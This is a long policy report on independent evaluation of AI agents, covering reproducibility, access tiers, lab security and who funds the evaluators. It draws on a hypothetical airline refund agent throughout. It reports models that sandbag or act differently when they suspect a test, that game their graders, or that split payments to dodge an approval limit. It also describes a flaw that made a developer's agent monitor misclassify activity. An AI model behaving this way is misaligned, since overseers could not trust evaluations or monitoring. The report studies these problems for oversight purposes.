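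IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning, and that outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research lack the time and access to test for it rigorously. Access to reasoning and training records is therefore a central issue in any agreement with a developer. Sandbagging could also distort measurements of evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, but that holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

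### Attempted remedies

One remedy is to make tests more realistic, for example by taking a real conversation, removing the model's last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues tried a version that replaced up to nine of the final messages. Which model took part in the original conversation still accounted for 8.4 to 11.3 per cent of the variation in ratings. The method therefore doesn't fix the bias in measuring awareness, but this result doesn't show that models can recognise tests built this way.

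Another remedy is to change the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues in which this reduced test-aware behaviour and made the model's output more like its output in real use. Outsiders can do this only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals. The test results also may not fully apply to the model that customers will use, since the altered model is slightly different.

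Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) want evaluators to plan for systems that understand their situation and reason strategically. They use game theory, the mathematics of how parties act in anticipation of one another, to examine the reasoning that a system is safe because it passed its tests. For a lab, the practical lesson is to ask before testing whether an agent that was only pretending to behave well would produce the same result as a well-behaved one, because a pass is weak evidence if it would.

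During a supervised trial, the airline can add test claims from passengers the lab has invented to its live inbox, with a supervisor holding each payment until someone has checked it. To behave well only in tests, the agent would have to find a few fakes among thousands of genuine emails. The test claims would have to look as untidy as the real ones, and the lab would still have to stop the agent from contacting anyone outside the trial. This method is less practical for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge.

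### Would two labs reach the same answer?

Two labs can get different results by chance alone. If each ran 300 independent trials of the same agent, and that agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time, their scores would differ by more than 4.8 percentage points about one time in 20. A larger gap usually means that the labs did something differently.

The clearest evidence that a score depends on how the test is run comes from a test of a model rather than an agent. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes how government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore each tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B in late 2024. On a set of school mathematics problems, their results at first differed by more than five percentage points. The three teams shared code and logs and traced the gap to differences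 in how their software extracted answers from the model's text and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the teams' scores differed because they chose to prompt the model differently. The American team got 82.7 after asking the model to reason step by step and spending extra time refining detailed instructions. With basic instructions, the Singaporean team got 77.5 and the British team 73.3. The American and British results were more than nine points apart, although the teams gave margins of error of only 0.3 and 0.4 points, which did not cover the effect of each team's choices. Agent tests involve many more such choices, including tools, scaffolds and simulated environments, so the results of labs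 that work separately will probably diverge more.

A second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third exercise, which Seah and colleagues report, was the first to test agents. Its participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain.

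One half of that exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages, once per task. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but risky, such as posting a file of tweets when one of them contained a password. Depending on the language, one agent passed 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks and the other 14 to 35 per cent.

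Grading was the main source of disagreement. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, two judge models differed from human graders on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, with averages of about 23 and 28 per cent. In most languages the judge models were more lenient than the humans. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, human graders failed it for partial compliance, while some judge models passed it because it had not finished.

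The human graders did not always agree either. They differed on whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some graders forced unclear cases into a pass or a fail, while others marked them as impossible to assess. Two labs could therefore see an agent behave the same way and publish different failure rates. The refund test has this problem too, unless the lab and the airline decide beforehand whether asking a supervisor after the first $300 payment counts as a failure.

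In the other half of the exercise, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two agents on hacking puzzles, starting from a common set-up and then each varying different settings. The choice of benchmark affected success rates the most, while most changes to instructions and tools made little difference. With standard instructions, one agent solved about 68 per cent of the puzzles in one benchmark and about 11 per cent in the other. Two labs could therefore both report accurate results and still give a government opposite impressions if one used only the easier benchmark and the other used only the harder one.

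Faults in the test environment may also have lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 per cent of one agent's failed runs and 40 per cent of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. The write-up's summary also mistakenly says that a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt agent F's performance, when the detailed analysis found that it hurt agent E's.

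This third exercise doesn't directly show whether two labs would agree about an agent, because the participants mostly divided the work instead of repeating it. Singapore and South Korea came closer with a joint test announced in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). Each country's institute ran the same 12 routine tasks, such as taking on a new employee, in its own test environment. None of the three agents completed every task correctly and without mishandling data. Agents often completed a task but looked at information they did not need.

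The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network plans to focus its next guidance on agents. Until regular proficiency tests exist, a lab about to publish an important result can take a cheaper precaution and ask a second lab to build its own version of part of the test from the written plan alone. If the results differ, the two labs can compare logs, as the three institutes did in 2024.

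### How to word the finding

The lab's plan should also state what each possible result would mean. France's INESIA recommends first asking which decision the work will inform and which results would change it. For the refund agent, the airline might require that fewer than 1 per cent of claims above $300 go through without approval. The lab can then report that the agent meets the requirement, that it does not, or that there is not enough evidence to tell.

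| Result | One-sided 95 per cent bound on the failure rate | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| No failures on 300 different claims, one run each | Below about 1 per cent | Requirement met, narrowly |
| 2 failures on 300 different claims | Upper bound of 2.1 per cent, lower bound of 0.1 per cent | Insufficient evidence |
| 12 failures on 300 different claims | Above 2.3 per cent | Requirement not met |
| No failures in 300 runs, ten on each of 30 claims | Below about 5.5 per cent, if the correlation is 0.5 | Insufficient evidence |

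The last line will annoy an airline whose agent has just passed 300 times in a row. The lab can lessen this by also stating what result would be enough. At the same correlation, the agent would need to pass every run on 165 different claims with ten runs each, or on 300 claims with one run each.

The number also needs its conditions. The lab should state the evaluation boundary beside it, and Kalkar and colleagues want the record to explain how each exclusion limits the conclusion. They would have assessors document the basis for every finding, favourable or not. For the 30 repeated claims, the lab might write:

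> We ran this version of the agent 300 times, ten times on each of 30 English-language claims above $300. It never paid more than $300 without approval. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same claim, this result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.5 per cent on similar claims. This is not enough evidence that the agent meets the 1 per cent requirement. In 12 runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. We did not test whether it behaves differently when it does not suspect a test.

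The last two sentences of that statement are separate from the statistics because no confidence bound covers the possibility that the agent behaved better because it recognised the test. Including that doubt in a single figure would make the figure look more precise than it is. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of the agent's test awareness alongside every safety result. The lab should also avoid words such as "safe" or "passed" without saying what they refer to, because readers will assume a broader claim than the test supports.

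*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a case, disclosed by Anthropic, in which a third-party evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. Declining was honest, and more useful to the public than a favourable report that the evaluator did not believe.

A lab that withholds its conclusion should still publish what it observed, because a model's suspicion that it is being tested does not weaken every observation equally. Good behaviour then proves little, but bad behaviour deserves a closer look even if the model thought nothing was real, because Claude attacked real companies under that same mistaken belief. If the refund agent splits a payment and writes that the passenger is probably fictional, the airline should know before the agent starts work.

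## What the lab is allowed to see

A lab needs only a working copy of the refund agent and the payment records to find out whether the agent splits payments. But the airline may also want to know whether the agent behaves well only because it recognises the test, or whether the developer would notice if the model began to misbehave. The lab can't answer those questions without records that the developer holds, however carefully it tests the agent from outside.

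### A ladder of access

The table is ordered from least to most access. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training.

| What the lab can see | Claims it can support | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How the product treats ordinary customers, with its safeguards on | What the model could do without those safeguards |
| A version with safeguards removed | How much harm a skilled person could do with the model | Whether the model held back on purpose |
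| The model's full written reasoning | Whether the model wrote about being tested, breaking a rule or holding back | Anything the model did not write down |
| Internal checkpoints and training transcripts | When a behaviour first appeared and whether training rewarded it | Whether the developer's staff noticed and acted |
| Documents, interviews and employee-like access | Whether the developer's monitoring and procedures work as it says | How the agent behaves in a customer's own systems |

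The public interface is enough for most of the airline's questions, because the airline's customers will use the model with its safeguards on. It is a poor basis for claims about dangerous abilities, because the safeguards may hide them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluations have tested models through an API, a connection that lets software send prompts and receive answers. This includes tests of unreleased models and of versions without safeguards.

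A model's written reasoning helps a lab tell whether the model cannot do a task or is just not doing it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers supplied their most capable internal models along with the models' raw reasoning. However, IAPS warns that competition could push developers towards model designs that do not reason in human-readable text, which would make access to the reasoning less valuable.

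Checkpoints and training transcripts let a lab trace a fault to its origin. Suppose the refund agent reports identity checks that it never made. Through the public interface, the lab could only count the false reports. With fuller access, it could give the same refund claim to successive checkpoints to find out when the false reports began, and then read transcripts from that stage of training to see whether the scoring had rewarded them.

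To check claims about the developer itself, a lab needs access to the developer's offices and staff. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one flaw METR found, in which changing a single software setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

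The ladder is a simplification, because a developer can give a lab confidential documents without access to any model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's internal report. Reviewers in that position can find gaps in the developer's argument, but they have to take the facts on trust. For an earlier review, METR also had written answers from Anthropic and interviews with key employees, so it could at least ask follow-up questions.

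Access has improved quickly. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data, model internals or even basic documents about training.

### What only the deployer has

All five kinds of access in the table come from the developer, which often has no record of what happens in the airline's systems. The airline holds the refund emails, the payment records, the complaints and the cases where a supervisor overruled the agent. Kalkar and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which companies that use AI built by others rarely get the information they need from the developer to evaluate it where they use it. A lab may therefore have to negotiate with both the developer and the airline.

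The airline's incident records give a skewed picture of refund errors, because a passenger who receives $80 too little may complain but one who receives $80 too much probably won't. The lab should therefore also draw claims at random from the full payment log and work out the correct refund for each. If the airline handles 60,000 claims a month and the lab finds six errors in a random sample of 600, the best estimate is about 600 errors a month, regardless of how many complaints the airline received.

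These logs contain passengers' names, journeys and sometimes medical reasons for cancelling. The airline can replace the names and card numbers before the lab sees them, as long as it does so consistently, because the lab must be able to tell when two payments went to the same person.

### Too late for whom?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, comes too late. It gives three reasons: some of the worst risks arise while the developer is using the model internally, often long before release; many risks depend as much on the developer's monitoring and procedures as on the model; and evaluation awareness can make the results unreliable.

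The Hugging Face incident supports the first two reasons. It happened during OpenAI's internal testing, and one of the models involved was never meant for release, so no pre-release test would have covered that model. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument, but the incident shows the same limitation of final-version testing regardless of who points it out.

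For a lab concerned with deployed products, the argument is much weaker. The refund agent cannot misdirect a payment until the airline switches it on, so testing the released model inside the airline's set-up is early enough. The airline would learn little from tests of an early checkpoint, because later training may have changed how the model behaves. Testing may even need to continue after the final version, because the airline may later add tools or fine-tune the model (train it further for its own field), and UK AISI counts both as reasons to test again.

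Test awareness does carry over, though, and habits from training can too. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models, as training went on, increasingly favoured what their grader would reward over what users asked for. A refund agent built on such a model might handle claims better when they looked like tests. The airline's lab can't investigate this alone, but it could use the findings of an assessor who had seen the training, and spend its own time on the booking system.

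### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment in September and set out its terms in October. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information about its safety work could help malicious people or competitors, so it prefers to show that information to evaluators who can then publish their reasoned conclusions.

Six METR staff have the deepest access. Сизов (2026) says in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that they have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. The company compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the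 largest banks. This comparison makes the arrangement look slightly stronger than it is, because a bank cannot decide to stop having examiners.

Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face. Tiers make sense if the evaluators do different work, since a specialist in biological weapons does not need to read the company's messages about monitoring software. But with tiers, "independently evaluated by" can describe very different amounts of access, so a buyer should ask which tier the evaluator was in.

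### OpenAI's four assessors

In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their inner workings. Each agreement covers a particular subject:

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
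| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The internal workings of models |

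Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Its staff can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether they get it, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the resulting access as "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

OpenAI's pilot falls short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI is running the pilot voluntarily.

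Goodfire's role is the furthest from a validation lab's. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make the models safer. That work is useful, but it is closer to consulting than to checking a claim on behalf of outsiders.

The narrower agreements have one advantage over Anthropic's, which is that readers will know roughly what Apollo set out to examine and can notice if the report omits part of it. Six people with access to almost everything at Anthropic must choose what to look at, so outsiders will find it harder to judge what they passed over. Still, an assessor confined to one training run will probably miss a problem in another, and that seems the greater danger after an incident that hardly anyone inside OpenAI saw coming.

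### What METR needs for its two assessments

METR's work at OpenAI shows how much material a serious assessment needs. OpenAI plans two assessments with METR, one of alignment and one of monitoring. In the first, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in a single reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving scores. METR will set its own priorities within that run, but will look particularly for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The two have agreed only provisionally on the monitoring assessment, for which METR published a proposal in October 2026. It would follow an earlier exercise in which METR stress-tested OpenAI's monitors.

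A lack of access limited the investigation of the Hugging Face incident that METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not ask the model involved any questions or look directly at infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In July 2026, METR published a list of the questions such investigations should answer and the access they might require. Drawing partly on METR's work, Charnock and colleagues say investigators may need the agents' transcripts, intermediate checkpoints, the relevant operating environments and enough computing capacity to run the models.

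Transcripts show what the model did. Checkpoints let the lab put an earlier version of the model back into the same situation to see whether it does the same thing again, or what it does if one detail changes. Computing capacity limits how rare a behaviour the lab can find, however much other access it has. If a model misbehaves in one run in 10,000, the lab needs about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. Doing that for ten checkpoints takes about 300,000 runs.

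### When access becomes evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how anyone can be sure that evaluations will produce useful results, now that developers have promised to let evaluators in. This objection applies to all these arrangements, because a lab can spend months in a developer's office, talk to everyone and still leave with only an impression.

METR's first major assessment under the new terms at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it. Readers therefore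 have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

Access is more likely to produce evidence if the lab starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. Suppose a developer says that its monitor catches 95 per cent of attempts by internal agents to exceed their authority. The lab could stage 200 violations, without telling the engineers when, and count the alerts. If the monitor caught 170, its success rate on violations of that kind would be 85 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 79 to 89 per cent, and the developer's claim would be wrong for those violations. The lab might miss this if it only read the design documents and interviewed the engineers, who would probably explain the monitor well and believe in it.

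The lab also needs to choose its own sample. If the developer picks 1,000 transcripts, they may all be genuine and still leave out the worst incidents. During the OpenAI investigation, METR and Redwood Research asked how staff had put the datasets together and then requested a fuller set of transcripts. They could ask because they were there, which is a good argument for embedding evaluators, but they still depended on OpenAI to supply the fuller set.

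Interviews are best treated as leads. OpenAI will not let Apollo publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This gives OpenAI some control over whether awkward remarks are published, though Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI declines to attest. The rule also encourages Apollo to rely on records and experiments, which are usually better evidence than casual conversation.

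The lab should list what it asked for and did not get, and say how each refusal affected its conclusions. Transluce has promised to do this. If the lab asked for May's monitoring records and received only June's, readers should know that its finding covers only June.

### The developer's secrets

Developers have good reasons to be careful about whom they let in. Their training methods are valuable to competitors, and some of the most valuable knowledge is never written down, so an evaluator may learn how engineers solve a problem by sitting near them. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may also say more in casual conversation than through formal channels, including concerns they have not raised with their managers.

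Remote access is also risky, because a thief who steals an evaluator's login details might copy the model, remove its safety controls or insert a hidden weakness. Having evaluators work on site can be safer for the developer because the sensitive material stays on its own machines.

Most of the protections come from older industries. Developers can vet evaluators, issue them with company devices, log what they open and screen what they take away. They can also limit access to what the assessment needs and require evaluators to keep it confidential. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank with read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer that does not let them copy it, and someone logs every visit. Developers could let evaluators read a model's training code under similar conditions.

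These precautions can also weaken the assessment. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, on grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. That is reasonable if OpenAI has to give its reasons, but a company could use the same power to keep out the person most likely to find a problem. Close supervision may discourage employees from speaking openly. Charnock and colleagues sensibly propose that evaluators get whatever they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing.

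Developers may also fear that an evaluator will find something embarrassing or legally damaging, but this worry deserves less protection. Charnock and colleagues cite the American bank Capital One, which a court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They argue that developers largely have to accept this risk, because finding such problems is the purpose of the assessment. But while assessments are voluntary, only developers that agree to them take the risk, which is an argument for making them compulsory.

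Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep their unpublished test questions from the developer. If the lab runs its refund claims on the developer's computers, the developer could train the next model on them, perhaps without meaning to. A lab that works on site should hold back some of its questions for a later test elsewhere.

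### The lab as a target

A lab that tests several developers' models may hold secrets belonging to all of them, which makes it an obvious target for theft. METR has disclosed two security incidents from the first half of 2026 and believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information in either.

In March, an attacker stole an access key from a METR researcher who was running agents on a personal cloud server, through an app that AI had largely written. A fault in the app silently switched off its login check and left it open to the internet for several days. The attacker asked an agent on the server for its key, and the agent provided it. The researcher had no access to confidential models, so the attacker could use only public ones.

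In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get at unreleased frontier models. METR watched them try stolen passwords, scan new services and send deceptive messages to staff, with AI agents doing much of the searching. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through a public website. A bug made unpublished results reachable, and the database contained some data from confidential models that should not have been there. METR took the website down when it learned of the attacks, then put it back a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found the bug. The attackers had tried the same page in passing, but METR saw no sign that they had discovered it.

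METR already had more protection than many small labs could afford. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which withholds information from most of its own staff. Such barriers kept the thief in March from reaching anything sensitive. They helped less in May, because someone had put data outside the barrier that should have protected it.

A lab can reduce the damage from a breach by keeping less data. It could do its most sensitive work on the developer's machines, take away only the results it needs and delete customer data on an agreed date. The lab testing the refund agent has no unreleased model to protect, but a file of passengers' itineraries would interest a criminal or a stalker, so the airline should check the lab's security before sending one.

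### Settling disputes over access

A lab will eventually ask for something a developer does not want to hand over. At OpenAI, Transluce would first take the disagreement to its contact at the company. It could then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise the matter with the committee directly. This is better than having no appeal, because the committee is independent of the managers who refused, but the committee still belongs to the organisation under assessment. Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators take especially serious or unresolved concerns to a government body as a last resort.

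Kalkar and colleagues propose arbitration for disputes over access, with the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent. The Act's rules on research data from very large online platforms show how an outsider could decide such disputes. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the researcher's independence, security and purpose before it sends the platform a request. The platform then has 15 days to object, and can do so only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must also suggest another way to meet the request. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

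That procedure would suit many disputes about AI. Suppose a lab wants every transcript from a training run and the developer objects that the transcripts would reveal its methods. The developer would have to offer an alternative, perhaps a random sample in a locked room with the training instructions blacked out, and an independent arbitrator would decide whether that was enough. The arbitrator would need technical advice, because a developer can always say that a sample is representative and few lawyers could tell whether it was.

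A 30-day procedure is slow when a model may be on sale within weeks. A quicker one could let the lab see the disputed material under strict confidentiality while the arbitrator considered what the lab could publish. This would not help if the developer objected to anyone seeing the material at all.

The larger difficulty is that an arbitrator appointed under a voluntary contract lacks the European regulator's statutory powers, and a developer that dislikes a ruling may decline to renew the contract. California's voluntary framework would not change this. Illinois, with its compulsory audits, is a more promising place to try binding arbitration, because an auditor there could refuse to sign the audit until it had seen the records, and the developer would still need one.

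## Who pays the lab and who chooses it

The developer currently usually chooses the lab, pays it and decides whether to hire it again, which gives the developer power over the lab's income as well as its access to the agent. This arrangement is called issuer-pays, after the banks and companies that issue bonds and pay for the credit ratings on them.

Suppose the supplier of the airline's refund agent asks three labs to quote for a test. Two would fail an agent that pays a $450 claim as $300 and then $150. The third would count these as two valid payments. The supplier hires the third lab, and the agent passes. Three months later, the supplier updates the agent and hires the same lab again. The other two can guess why they lost the work, and one may relax its rule before the next quote, without anyone having offered a bribe or falsified a log.

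Shopping around for a lab distorts results even if no lab lowers its standards. Suppose five labs each have a 20 per cent chance of passing a faulty agent by mistake, and their mistakes are independent. A supplier that can try all five and publish only the best result has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of an undeserved pass, compared with 20 per cent if it hires only one. Buyers therefore need to know how many labs the supplier tried. They could learn this from a public register if labs had to record each test there before starting it.

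Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the standard example of what can go wrong when the party being rated chooses and pays the rater. Banks packaged risky mortgages into securities and paid government-designated agencies to rate them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency went to another. Investors relied on the ratings, and the value of the securities collapsed with the housing market. The agencies had also underestimated how many mortgages could fail at once, so their fees don't explain the whole disaster, but there is some evidence that the fees mattered. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when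 the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

### The Gujarat trial

In that paper, Duflo and her co-authors mainly describe a two-year experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditor. They ran it with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state had required many of its dirtier plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator.

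The plants chose and paid their own auditors, and the going rate for an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements. This happened under licensing rules that looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, and each team could audit at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. The case suggests that licensing alone may not keep AI validation labs honest.

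The trial covered all 473 plants that were subject to the audit rule in two regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned 233 plants at random to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. They made four changes for the first group:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Plants under the old system reported paying about $480 on average.
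- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy, as measured by these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Towards the end of the second year, engineers also back-checked some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. Those auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

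The reforms cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants assigned to them than at plants under the old system. This suggests that the reforms changed firms' incentives rather than attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the reforms. Auditors placed 39 per cent of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

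The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, but part of that gap came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator treated violations. It rarely closed a plant or cut off its power for a small violation, but it threatened or took such action in more than 70 per cent of cases above ten times the limit. They tentatively estimate the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

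The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped just when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They also doubt some changes would work alone. Higher fees without back-checks, for example, would let auditors keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

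### What would carry over to AI

Much of this would work for the refund agent. The fare rules determine what each passenger should get, so a second lab could repeat a fifth of the test claims without warning the first. An accuracy bonus would have to allow for some variation, since two careful labs can get different results by chance.

The Gujarat design is much harder to apply to questions such as whether an agent would try to undermine human control. Engineers can measure smoke from the same chimney with the same instruments. There are no settled methods for measuring this risk, as Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. If two labs disagreed about such an agent, nobody could tell which had earned the bonus. Paying them to agree might only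 encourage both to give the conventional answer.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish a plant based on an honest report, whereas a developer in a voluntary scheme can ignore one. It had 42 active audit firms in the first year, all measuring the same pollutants by standard procedures, but random assignment makes little difference if only two labs in the world can do a particular test.

### Where the pressure comes from

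A lab under direct contract faces pressure from whoever might hire it again. Illinois wrote this arrangement into law in July 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that from January 2028 the state will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. The developers will still hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. Requiring audits may even increase demand for lenient auditors, because companies that volunteer for an audit usually want a credible one, while some that have to buy one will want whatever is cheapest and least trouble.

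Anthropic says an evaluator should own no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This is a good rule. It would exclude a small lab that earned most of its income from the developer it evaluated. It does less to ensure the independence of a large consulting firm, which can do without the fee for one evaluation but may hope to win other business from the developer. Anthropic still decides which evaluators to invite.

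Paying the lab in advance helps a little, because the developer can't withhold the fee after a bad result, but the developer can still choose another lab next time. Credit rating agencies agreed to a similar rule in 2008, when a settlement with New York's attorney general required upfront payment for ratings.

The airline, rather than the supplier, could hire the lab. Before it buys the agent, the airline has good reason to want an accurate report, because it will pay for wrong refunds. After buying the agent, it may prefer a flattering report to show a regulator or a court. Other airlines would also benefit from a published report without paying for it, so each airline has a reason to wait for another to commission one.

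A lab funded by philanthropy doesn't need to charge a fee for its tests. METR's *Updates* reports that the nonprofit raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, for work that includes studying autonomous capabilities, assessing monitoring systems and investigating incidents. Donors gain nothing from a lenient report unless they have a stake in a developer. But they do influence what a lab studies, and few donors who worry about AI escaping human control will pay to test how often an airline's agent issues wrong refunds. Donors can also lose interest, so a lab that has hired dozens of people on a three-year grant will be very attentive to what its donors want in the final year.

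A lab that charges nothing may still need the developer's invitation. METR's staff worked unpaid when they investigated the Hugging Face incident, but Platformer points out that OpenAI let them in voluntarily and did not have to make so much detail public. The developers in METR's risk assessment pilot earlier that year also took part voluntarily. Who chooses the lab matters even when the lab isn't paid, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful.

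A tax-funded lab faces pressure from ministers and legislators, who can cut its budget or tell it to look at something else, and from developers that lobby them. Government pay scales also make it hard to compete with developers for staff. Some people object to taxpayers paying to check private products. Kalkar and colleagues cite the legal scholar Steven Shavell's argument that companies engaged in risky activities know more about the risks than anyone else but may invest too little in reducing them, and conclude that the companies should pay. But if a foreign developer releases an open model and never asks for an assessment, the lab has no customer to charge, so a government that wants to know what the model can do will have to pay for the tests itself.

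Under a user-fee system, the companies being reviewed pay a public body. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. A company that dislikes its reviewer cannot take the drug to a rival agency, so it has much less to offer in return for leniency. The industry as a whole still has influence, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years. Before each renewal, the industry negotiates targets with the agency and can push for faster reviews.

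The comparison with drugs is imperfect because the fees pay for officials to review the evidence, not for the clinical trials, which the drug company runs or pays someone else to run. A lab that sends 300 claims to a refund agent is doing the equivalent of a trial.

### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay for validation but have no say in which lab does it. The law would require companies to pay into a fund in advance, and a fund administrator would choose the labs and pay them. The administrator would sit within the body that designates labs but be governed separately, without labs or companies taking part. A publicly accountable body would approve the administrator's fees and budget, and an independent auditor would check its accounts every year.

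The fund would have five accounts:

| Account | What it pays for | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
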